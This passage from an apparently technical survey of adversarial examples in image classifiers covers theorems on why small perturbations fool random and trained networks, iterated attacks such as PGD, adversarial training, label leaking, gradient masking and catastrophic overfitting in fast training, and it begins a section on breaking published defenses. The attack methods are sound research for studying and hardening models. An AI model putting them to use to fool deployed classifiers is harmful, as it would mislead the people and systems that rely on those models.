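Several of these explanations describe the same networks at different levels. A boundary can lean toward directions of low variance because those directions contain non-robust features, as in the example with two numbers. A network may store those features in superposition, which would make them easier to disturb. Gorton and Lewis themselves explain the relabeling experiment as perturbations encoding combinations of useful features. Any of these could produce a large class region. The weaker form of the linear account also fits, since it describes how an attacker finds the direction but explains little about why the direction exists.

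The evidence conflicts with the claim that an image and its adversarial example lie on one linear piece of the network, and with the claim that overfitting accounts for all adversarial examples of deep networks. Only one of the remaining causes can be the main one, and experiments could test which.

If overfitting causes adversarial examples, ordinary training on much more data should make networks harder to fool. Non-robust features should remain even with more data, because they also help networks classify new images. Researchers could also estimate how many adversarial examples are bugs in Nakkiran's sense by repeating the relabeling experiment with many attacks and measuring how much a new network learns from each.

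A test to separate superposition from non-robust features would need a network with enough dimensions to give every feature its own direction, trained in the ordinary way on the same images. This network should be robust if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, and about as vulnerable as the original network if the main cause is fragile patterns in the data. The example with two numbers already shows that adversarial examples can occur without superposition, because its classifier has a dimension for each feature and still fails.

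Testing the account based on dimension requires a method that shrinks the class regions without training on adversarial examples. If that method raised robust accuracy under strong attacks, the dimension would be more than a symptom of vulnerability. A useful test of the linear account would compare networks whose gradients are equally large but change at different rates along the attack.

Researchers have proved that networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data, can also have adversarial examples. This result further constrains all the explanations that start from the data.

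## Theorems about why small perturbations suffice

A theorem about adversarial examples applies to every network that meets its assumptions, not just to the trained networks tested in an experiment. Three kinds of assumption imply that adversarial examples exist: random weights, images that spread widely over the space of possible images, and training that runs until the loss vanishes. Most of the theorems use the l2 norm and consider two classes, which the network distinguishes by the sign of its single output.

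### Networks with random weights

A network starts training with random weights. It has learned nothing, so its answers are neither right nor wrong, and an adversarial example is simply a nearby input that gives the output the opposite sign. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, studied fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They fixed any non-zero input $x$ with $d$ values and proved that, with a probability approaching 1 as $d$ grows, following the gradient flips the sign within a distance of about

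$$\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. This ratio is the root-mean-square of the input's values. If the values of an image have a root-mean-square of 0.5, the distance is about 0.5 at any resolution, which happens to be the l2 budget that Ilyas and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

For an input of length $\sqrt{d}$, the output is at most about $\sqrt{\log d}$, so moving the input along the gradient, in the direction that brings the output toward zero, must flip the sign if the gradient stays longer than some constant along the path. At any point, the gradient of a ReLU network is the product of its weight matrices, with the columns for inactive units set to zero. The layers have to shrink in width so that each random matrix has many more columns than rows. Such a matrix can lose a large share of its columns and still produce outputs in every direction, which keeps the product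 from getting close to zero.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed the need for a narrow hidden layer and replaced the gradual descent with one straight step. Their network has $k$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\, \psi(w_j \cdot x)$$

Here $\psi$ is the activation function, each $a_j$ is 1 or −1 at random, and the entries of each $w_j$ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance $1/d$. The input has length $\sqrt{d}$, so each $w_j \cdot x$ has variance $\|x\|^2/d = 1$. A sum of $k$ terms with random signs grows like $\sqrt{k}$, and the factor in front of the sum cancels this growth, so the output is of constant order however large $d$ and $k$ are. The length of the gradient is also of constant order. With ReLUs, both $f(x)^2$ and $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$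 average 1/2.

If $f$ were linear, a step of length $|f(x)| / \|\nabla f(x)\|$ along the gradient would bring the output to zero, and a slightly longer one would flip its sign. In a wide ReLU network, this ratio behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so it is typically a little under 1 and is below 2 in about 95% of cases. With $d = 3{,}072$, the input has length 55.4, so steps of length 1 and 2 are 1.8% and 3.6% of the input's length. These are estimates of the typical size. The theorem contains unspecified constants and doesn't guarantee them for this $d$.

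The value and the gradient at $x$ are not enough for a proof. The function $e^{-t}$ has a value of 1 and a slope of −1 at $t = 0$, so its tangent line reaches zero at $t = 1$, but the function itself never does. What matters is the gradient along the whole step:

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla f(x + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt$$

Bubeck and colleagues proved that the gradient hardly changes over any distance much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$. With a smooth activation, the second derivative in one fixed direction is only about $1/d$. In the worst direction it is larger, about $1/\sqrt{d}$ up to logarithmic factors, so a step of length 1 still changes the gradient by only a small fraction of its norm.

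A ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so for ReLU networks they counted how many units the perturbation switches on or off. At $d = 3{,}072$, a fixed perturbation of length 1 at right angles to the input switches only about 0.6% of them. But the attack's direction depends on the weights, so the proof has to bound this number for all perturbations at once. This requires somewhat more than $d$ hidden units, but fewer than exponentially many in $d$. With a smooth activation, the proof needs only the upper limit.

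In their experiments, a gradient step flipped the sign of the network's output for all 10,000 random inputs once $d$ and $k$ were above about 50. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, though these needed larger $d$ and $k$.

Bubeck and colleagues present the result as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear hypothesis. That seems right for random networks, because the function is almost linear over the entire distance the attack covers. An FGSM step has about 80% of the effect of a gradient step with the same l2 length, so it also succeeds. For ReLU networks, the direction $\sum_j a_j w_j$, which doesn't depend on the input, would also work.

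The theorem may not apply to trained networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured large gradient changes in them, whereas the gradient in the proof is nearly constant. The theorem also holds for most weights, not all, and training could lead to exceptions, as adversarial training is designed to do.

The only direct comparison between random and trained networks is a small MNIST experiment by Daniely and Schacham. They trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones and scaled the images to a length of 28, so that $\|x\|/\sqrt{d} = 1$. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units, only around a tenth of the image's length. That is somewhat further than the typical distance in a random network.

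### Deeper and convolutional random networks

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extended the one-step result to fully connected networks of any constant depth, provided no layer is exponentially wider than another. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) removed the conditions on width.

Most image classifiers of that period were convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so it contains far fewer independent random numbers than a fully connected layer of the same size. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) gives a proof for these networks. Suppose the input has $n$ positions with $d$ channels each, and apply the same rotation to the $d$ numbers at every position. The random weights of the first layer have no preferred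 direction, so the output has the same distribution for every rotated input. If the activation is odd, meaning that $\psi(-t) = -\psi(t)$, negating the input negates the output. Half of the rotated inputs then have an output of zero or more, and half have an output of zero or less.

The last step of the proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which gives a minimum size for the neighborhood of a set. In many dimensions, the neighborhood of any set that contains half the rotated inputs contains nearly all of them, so the original input is usually close to one whose output has the opposite sign. The proof works for any depth and width after the first layer. ReLUs aren't odd functions, but Daniely proved a similar result for ReLU networks with constant depth and enough channels in every layer.

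The proof doesn't provide a way to find the perturbation. The guaranteed distance is about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of channels, not the total number of values, though the distance is shorter for a typical input. A color photograph has three channels, but the theorem for odd activations requires an even number, because negation is a rotation only in an even number of dimensions. Even if we ignore this requirement and put $d = 3$ into the formula, the guaranteed perturbation is at least 2.7 times as long as the image.

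Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, lowered the bound on the distance to about $\|x\|/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the total number of input values. This matches the result for fully connected networks and is essentially the shortest possible, since even a random linear function needs a perturbation that long. They also proved that a single gradient step finds the adversarial example with probability at least 95%.

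The theorem requires a smooth activation, which rules out the ReLU but not its smooth variants. It also requires a constant depth and a number of channels that doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next. Every layer, including the input, must have at least a constant times $\log P$ channels, where $P$ is the number of positions. The proof needs this last condition because it uses a Fourier transform to split each convolution into many small random matrices, roughly one per frequency, and none of them can stretch its input by an unusual amount. More channels make such stretching less likely. A color photograph has three channels at any resolution, so the theorem doesn't apply to photographs once they are large enough.

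### The geometry of the data

In the theorems so far, adversarial examples result from properties of the network. If they resulted instead from how images are distributed in input space, no classifier could avoid them.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, proved a result of this type for an artificial dataset. One class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and the other over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center. Suppose a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, with $\mu$ at most one half. The average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is then at most of the order of

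$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives $2.33/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.10$, although two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21.

Small perturbations suffice because almost the entire surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one places the poles. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. But even a cap that contains only 1% of the surface reaches down to a height of 0.10 above the equator, so most points are close to an error.

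Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points from the two spheres. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points, yet a gradient search confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. These adversarial examples are ordinary members of the class, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples must lie off the surface where real data lie.

However, adversarial examples are avoidable on this dataset. A classifier that compares an input's length with 1.15 makes no errors and withstands every perturbation shorter than 0.15. A network with quadratic units learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points. The theorem shows only that when a classifier makes a few errors, almost every input is close to one of them.

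*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) derives bounds that include this one as a special case. But Gilmer and colleagues showed that such a bound can't explain why errors are so close to the digits in MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a network about as accurate as this one to be five times as robust.

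Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem for images whose values lie between 0 and 1, which fill a cube. Take a class $c$ to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let $U_c$ be the highest probability density of that class, where images spread evenly over the cube have a density of 1. A random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an l2 distance of $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least

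$$1 - U_c\, \frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

The proof again uses an isoperimetric inequality. The other classes cover at least half the cube, so all but at most a fraction $e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}/(2\pi\epsilon)$ of the cube lies within $\epsilon$ of them. The safe images of class $c$ all lie in the remaining part, where the density is at most $U_c$, so the probability of drawing a safe image is at most $U_c$ times that fraction.

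With $U_c = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the probability is 99.97% in any number of dimensions. This result depends heavily on the even spread. If a class instead fills a smaller cube with sides of 0.9, it is still far more varied than any set of photographs, but with 3,072 values $U_c$ rises to $0.9^{-3072}$, or about $e^{324}$. The formula then gives no guarantee unless $\epsilon$ exceeds about 7.1, which is four times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows.

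For the l-infinity norm, the theorem guarantees little even when the images are spread evenly. For example, if the class depends only on whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5, a classifier that checks this pixel has a robust accuracy of about 94% at a budget of 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the guarantee is close to the best possible for this norm, so a better proof couldn't strengthen it much.

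Real images are concentrated, because neighboring pixels resemble each other, and nobody knows $U_c$ for photographs. Shafahi and colleagues compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 classifier was much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this partly to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which should mean a lower $U_c$. They also proved that enlarging the digits by copying pixels doesn't change the fundamental limit, apart from a matching increase in the length of the perturbation. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's earlier result for linear classifiers.

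Daniely and Schacham raise a more basic objection, based on human vision.

 

A theorem about every possible classifier also applies to a person who sorts photographs. If its assumptions held for photographs at small $\epsilon$, tiny perturbations would change what people see in them. Adversarial examples are puzzling because this doesn't happen. Either photographs are too concentrated to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, or the theorem applies only at values of $\epsilon$ where people notice the change. Daniely and Schacham therefore consider the most interesting cases to be those where a robust classifier exists but the network is still vulnerable.

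### Training that passes over a robust network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can produce a non-robust network even when a robust one exists. They considered ReLU networks with one hidden layer and $m$ training inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$, any two of which are nearly perpendicular. One robust network gives each input its own hidden unit, which stays off for all the others. Changing this network's classification of any training input takes a perturbation proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, the length of the input.

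Training leads elsewhere. Vardi and colleagues analyzed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Earlier work had shown that once such training classifies every training input correctly, the weights keep growing, but their direction settles on a stationary point of this problem:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

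Training thus favors small weights that still give every training input an output of at least 1 on the correct side. This preference, which nobody wrote into the loss, is an example of implicit bias. For a linear classifier, it also maximizes the distance to the boundary. Vardi and colleagues proved that for these networks it does the opposite, and that every stationary point is vulnerable to a perturbation along

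$$z = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i x_i, \qquad \|z\| = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2 m}}\right)$$

where $c$ is a lower bound on the share of each class and $\eta$ is a positive number. Subtracting $z$ from any training input of the positive class, or adding it to any of the negative class, changes the answer.

They illustrate the conflict with $d$ inputs, each of which has the value $\sqrt{d}$ in one place and zeros elsewhere. Half belong to each class. Two networks with one hidden unit per input both give outputs of exactly 1 or −1:

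| | Robust network | Network with smaller weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of unit $j$ | $2x_j/d$ | $x_j/d$ |
| Bias of each unit | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of all squared weights and biases, $d = 3{,}072$ | 6,148 | 3,073 |
| Perturbation length | at least 27.7 to flip the sign | 2.83 is enough |

In the robust network, the bias keeps every other unit well below zero, but in the second network those units are exactly at zero, so even a tiny change in the right direction activates them. The perturbation adds a small multiple of every input of the opposite class. Each of the 1,536 units for that class then contributes only 4/3,072, but together they shift the output by 2, from 1 to −1. Many small effects add up, as in the linear argument.

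The theorem is also consistent with the linear explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between models. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it works on every network that this kind of training might produce, whatever its width or initial weights. When the classes are the same size, the perturbation points along the difference between the class averages, the direction that Tramèr and colleagues used to fool several models without access to any of them.

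However, the proof doesn't rely on the network being linear around the input. It moves the input in two stages. The units for the opposite class may still be off during the first stage, and all of them are certain to push the output toward the wrong sign only during the second. The gradient at the starting point may therefore contain no information about the direction. In the example, software that sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0 computes the gradient from the one active unit alone, and a step along that gradient would have to reduce the entire input to zero just to bring the output to zero.

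The conditions are far from those of practical training. The number of training inputs can be at most

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

where $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two of them. For random inputs with 3,072 values, this allows fewer than ten, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. An extension of the theorem allows any number of inputs, as long as those with an output of exactly 1 or −1 meet the condition. In experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ random inputs, one short perturbation still changed the answer for all the inputs close to this minimum, which made up at least 92% of the total. Widths from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

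The labels in these experiments were random too, so the networks could only memorize them. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and applies to the training inputs, not new images. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) treats data confined to a low-dimensional subspace, but it also covers only two-layer networks. None of these theorems applies to a deep convolutional network trained on photographs for a limited number of steps.

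The example with one unit per input shows why a failed one-step attack is weak evidence of robustness. A tiny random shift of the input turns on about half of the units for the opposite class, and an attacker can then use the gradient at the shifted point to find a short perturbation that could not be found from the gradient at the original input.

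## Iterated attacks and the failure of one-step training

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then moves every pixel as far as the budget allows. If the gradient changes along the way, the step can end at an image that the network still classifies correctly. The natural remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method:

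$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

Clipping treats each pixel value separately. It moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to the nearest allowed value and keeps every value within the valid pixel range. Because an l-infinity budget describes a box, this gives the closest allowed image, which makes clipping a projection. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 per iteration on the 0–255 scale and ran $\min(\epsilon + 4,\, 1.25\epsilon)$ iterations. For $\epsilon = 8$, that is 10 iterations, enough to reach the edge of the box.

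*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compared several attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, at a budget of 16 pixel steps. The error rate was 65% under FGSM, 78% under the basic iterative method and almost 100% under a third attack, which uses the same small steps to raise the probability of the class that the network rates least likely. So nearly every image had an adversarial example within the budget, and the basic iterative method failed to find about a fifth of them.

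Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same update but started from a random point in the box. This combination of a random start, small signed steps and projection is what researchers now usually mean by projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attack climbs the loss, so it descends only on the negative loss.)

### Two pixels by hand

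Suppose that an image has two pixels, the budget is 3 pixel steps and each iteration moves a pixel by 2. Let the lead of the wrong class over the correct one be

$$s(\delta) = -10 + 2.5\,\delta_1 + \delta_2 - \delta_1\delta_2$$

The classifier errs when $s$ is positive. With only two classes, the loss rises with $s$, so the attacker needs only the sign of each component of the gradient $\nabla s = (2.5 - \delta_2,\; 1 - \delta_1)$.

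At the original image the gradient is (2.5, 1). FGSM therefore raises both pixels by 3 and reaches a lead of −8.5, and the classifier is still right. The iterated attack, starting from the same point, does better:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Perturbation after the step | After projection | Lead $s$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2.5, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | −7 |
| 2 | (0.5, −1) | (4, 0) | (3, 0) | −2.5 |
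| 3 | (2.5, −2) | (5, −2) | (3, −2) | 1.5 |
| 4 | (4.5, −2) | (5, −4) | (3, −3) | 3.5 |

Raising the first pixel reverses the effect of the second, and the attack can correct for this because it computes a new gradient at every step. The result also depends on the starting point. From (−2, 1), the same procedure passes through (0, 3) and (−2, 3) and stops at (−3, 3), where the lead is −5.5 and the gradient points out of the box in both coordinates. It misses the adversarial example in the opposite corner.

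### Training against the worst perturbation

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for adversarial training, whose goal they stated as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, and the outer minimization trains the weights to keep that loss small. If the loss is small for every allowed perturbation of an image, none of them can fool the network. But PGD finds a perturbation with high loss, not necessarily the highest, so a small loss during training doesn't prove that the true maximum is small.

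Each training step uses PGD to perturb a batch of images, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images while holding the perturbations fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring how the perturbations depend on the weights, provided the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network under PGD, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall consistently during training.

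"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box of allowed perturbations, yet their losses were very similar, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The paper conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses, so a network robust to PGD would resist all such attacks.

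"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledged that isolated, higher maxima could still exist. The agreement between runs is weak evidence against them, because all 100,000 runs would miss a maximum that the gradients don't lead to. Restarts can also matter when runs reach similar losses, since those losses can fall on either side of a decision boundary. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, a PGD-trained network kept an accuracy of 93.2% under a 40-step attack with one start, but 90.4% when the attack had 20 starts.

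PGD training worked much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. The network also had to be large, because small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

### Label leaking

Training with an attack of $N$ steps typically takes about $N$ times as long as ordinary training, which made one-step training attractive for large networks. In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on a mixture of unmodified images and one-step adversarial examples. They compared FGSM with a single step toward the least likely class, and used the same attack for training and testing. The accuracies, with budgets in pixel steps, were:

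| Attack | Unmodified images | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step toward the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The network trained on FGSM examples was 12 points more accurate on attacked images than on the originals. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and a single step is so predictable that the network can learn to recognize the label from the perturbation. The effect vanished with the step toward the least likely class, which doesn't use the correct label. They also found weak label leaking in the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with FGSM, which leaked 79 of 10,000 labels at a budget of 0.3.

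Label leaking may not come only from the model recognizing a pattern. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it even when the attack didn't use the correct label, and attributes it to one-step training itself. After such training, a step in the attack's direction can lower the loss instead of raising it.

Avoiding label leaking didn't make the network robust. At a budget of 8, a network trained on steps toward the least likely class was 74.5% accurate under the one-step attack but only 3.0% accurate under the iterated version. Without adversarial training, accuracy under the iterated attack was 1.8%.

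### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a network can reach a low loss on one-step examples either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface so curved that the one-step attack produces harmless perturbations. The training objective doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

To find out which had happened, they examined the adversarially trained Inception v3 from the ImageNet experiments. On an ordinary Inception v3, one step reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterated attack reached. On the trained network it reached 7%. The gradients hadn't vanished, since their average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network. But the loss curved sharply close to each image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the rest of the box. The error rates at a budget of 16/256 show the consequences:

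| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps of half the budget | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step of half the budget, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Two gradient steps worked better against the ordinary network than a random step followed by a gradient step. Against the network trained on one-step adversarial examples, starting with the random step worked better.

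Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients no longer help an attacker find its adversarial examples, though the examples still exist. It raises accuracy under gradient attacks without raising robust accuracy. One symptom is that examples transferred from another network fool the network more often than a direct attack does, as in the second row of the table. Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had already shown this symptom.

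Tramèr and colleagues proposed computing some of the training examples on other, fixed networks, so that training couldn't weaken the attack. For Inception v3, this reduced the error rate under the strongest of their transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%, while the error rate on unmodified images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. It didn't protect the network against white-box attacks with several steps. They also trained an MNIST network on the attack with the random first step. The network was over 90% accurate under that attack and 18.0% accurate under 20 steps of PGD.

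### One-step training that works, until it doesn't

Three years later, a different random step gave a much better result. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, drew the starting point uniformly from the whole box, took one signed gradient step and projected the result back. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts:

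| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

To rule out gradient masking on a smaller problem, they also trained MNIST networks and checked them with the exact verification method of Tjeng and colleagues. At a budget of 0.1, verified accuracy was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training, so one-step training can produce real robustness, at least in a small network.

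In the failed runs, the network first became somewhat robust, then its accuracy under PGD suddenly fell to 0%, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training just before the collapse preserved some of the robustness. When the attack used in training started from the original image, stopping early gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD but only 71.14% on clean images.

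They suspected that FGSM fails because it only produces perturbations at the corners of the box, whereas a random start also yields perturbations inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by training with PGD but moving every perturbation to a corner. The robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so using only corners doesn't explain the failure.

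They proposed that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. For a step of size $\alpha$ on images with $d$ values, the expected l2 length is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and a random start, a step of 10/255 gives a perturbation about 89% as long as that of FGSM. A step of 16/255 gives the full length, and the random-start run with that step collapsed. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should then work about as well as a random start. With early stopping, it reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start.

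A shorter perturbation delays the collapse but does not prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random-start training worked for budgets up to 9/255 but gave 0% accuracy under PGD at 10/255. Longer training can also trigger the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70 (an epoch is one pass through the training images).

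### The loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere in the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point $x + \eta$ in the box around it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x J(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big]$$

This gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear in the box and about 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. They tracked it while training a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Up to about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so a single step raised the loss almost as much as many steps did. Then, within one epoch, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

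They reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise. On an unmodified image nearly all of its ReLUs were off, but faint random noise switched on almost half of them, which changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't find particular filters responsible for the collapse.

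GradAlign, a method designed to prevent the collapse, adds a penalty to the training loss equal to 1 minus the gradient alignment. With this penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 didn't collapse even at 32/255, though it took about three times as long as plain FGSM training. Because the penalty acts directly on local linearity, this result is better evidence that losing linearity causes the collapse than the simultaneous drop in alignment and accuracy. The ImageNet results fit this explanation less well. At 6/255, the run with a random start lost its robustness after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not.

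The reason training takes this route is less clear. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that random-start training succeeds because it can recover from a collapse. It reports that plain FGSM training also stayed robust when each collapse was followed by a few batches of PGD training. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the onset of collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which fail to mislead the network being trained. On this account, training on these examples distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them, and suppressing them can prevent the collapse. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) judges that work on earlier remedies, including GradAlign, doesn't adequately explain the mechanism.

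### Whether the path of an attack predicts robustness

If the gradients change suddenly during the collapse, the path that PGD takes might indicate how robust a network is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded such paths for three versions of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale pictures of clothing. One version had ordinary training, and the other two had PGD training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For 3,000 correctly classified images per version, Durgule recorded the loss at each of 20 steps, the cosine between successive gradients and the first step at which the network misclassified the image.

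The two adversarially trained versions had similar loss curves along paths recorded at a budget of 0.1, with final averages of 0.388 and 0.440. This would be expected, since the two networks were about equally robust at that budget, with accuracies under PGD of 72.98% and 75.26%. Durgule concludes that the loss along the path doesn't reveal robustness, but does so by comparing these curves with the accuracies at a budget of 0.2, which were 8.35% and 68.24%.

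Durgule also finds that the number of steps before the first error best distinguishes the networks. This is close to measuring robust accuracy, since an image counts as robust if the network classifies it correctly at all 20 steps.

The gradients support the title better. At the first step, the average cosine was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, but their accuracies at the recorded budget differed by only about two points. In this one small network, the smoothness of the path was a poor predictor of robustness.

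### Linearity as a product of training

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed near-linearity to how designers build networks, but later experiments show that it also depends heavily on training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18 had a gradient alignment of about 0.85 at random initialization, consistent with theorems showing that the gradients of random networks hardly change over short distances. With the same architecture, alignment was near 0.05 after FGSM training collapsed, while GradAlign kept it high.

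The collapsed networks also provide the test missing from the 2014 RBF experiment. A collapsed ResNet-18 is far from linear within the perturbation budget, yet it still classifies about 85% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. FGSM, which relies on linearity, barely lowers this accuracy, but PGD reduces it to zero. The network's non-linearity therefore makes FGSM ineffective without removing the adversarial examples.

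GradAlign makes FGSM-trained networks more robust at large perturbation budgets by keeping them closer to linear, which lets the one-step attack find the worst perturbation during training. Like Sotoudeh and Thakur's segment counts, this is evidence against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

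## Published defenses attacked again

One-step training can accidentally make a network's gradients useless to an attacker. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers found the same fault in many published defenses of other kinds, several of which had withstood every attack their authors tried.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation trains one network on the outputs of another, usually to obtain a smaller network. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues adapted it as a defense and reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their version uses two networks of the same size and a softmax with a temperature $T$, which makes the probabilities more even when it is high:

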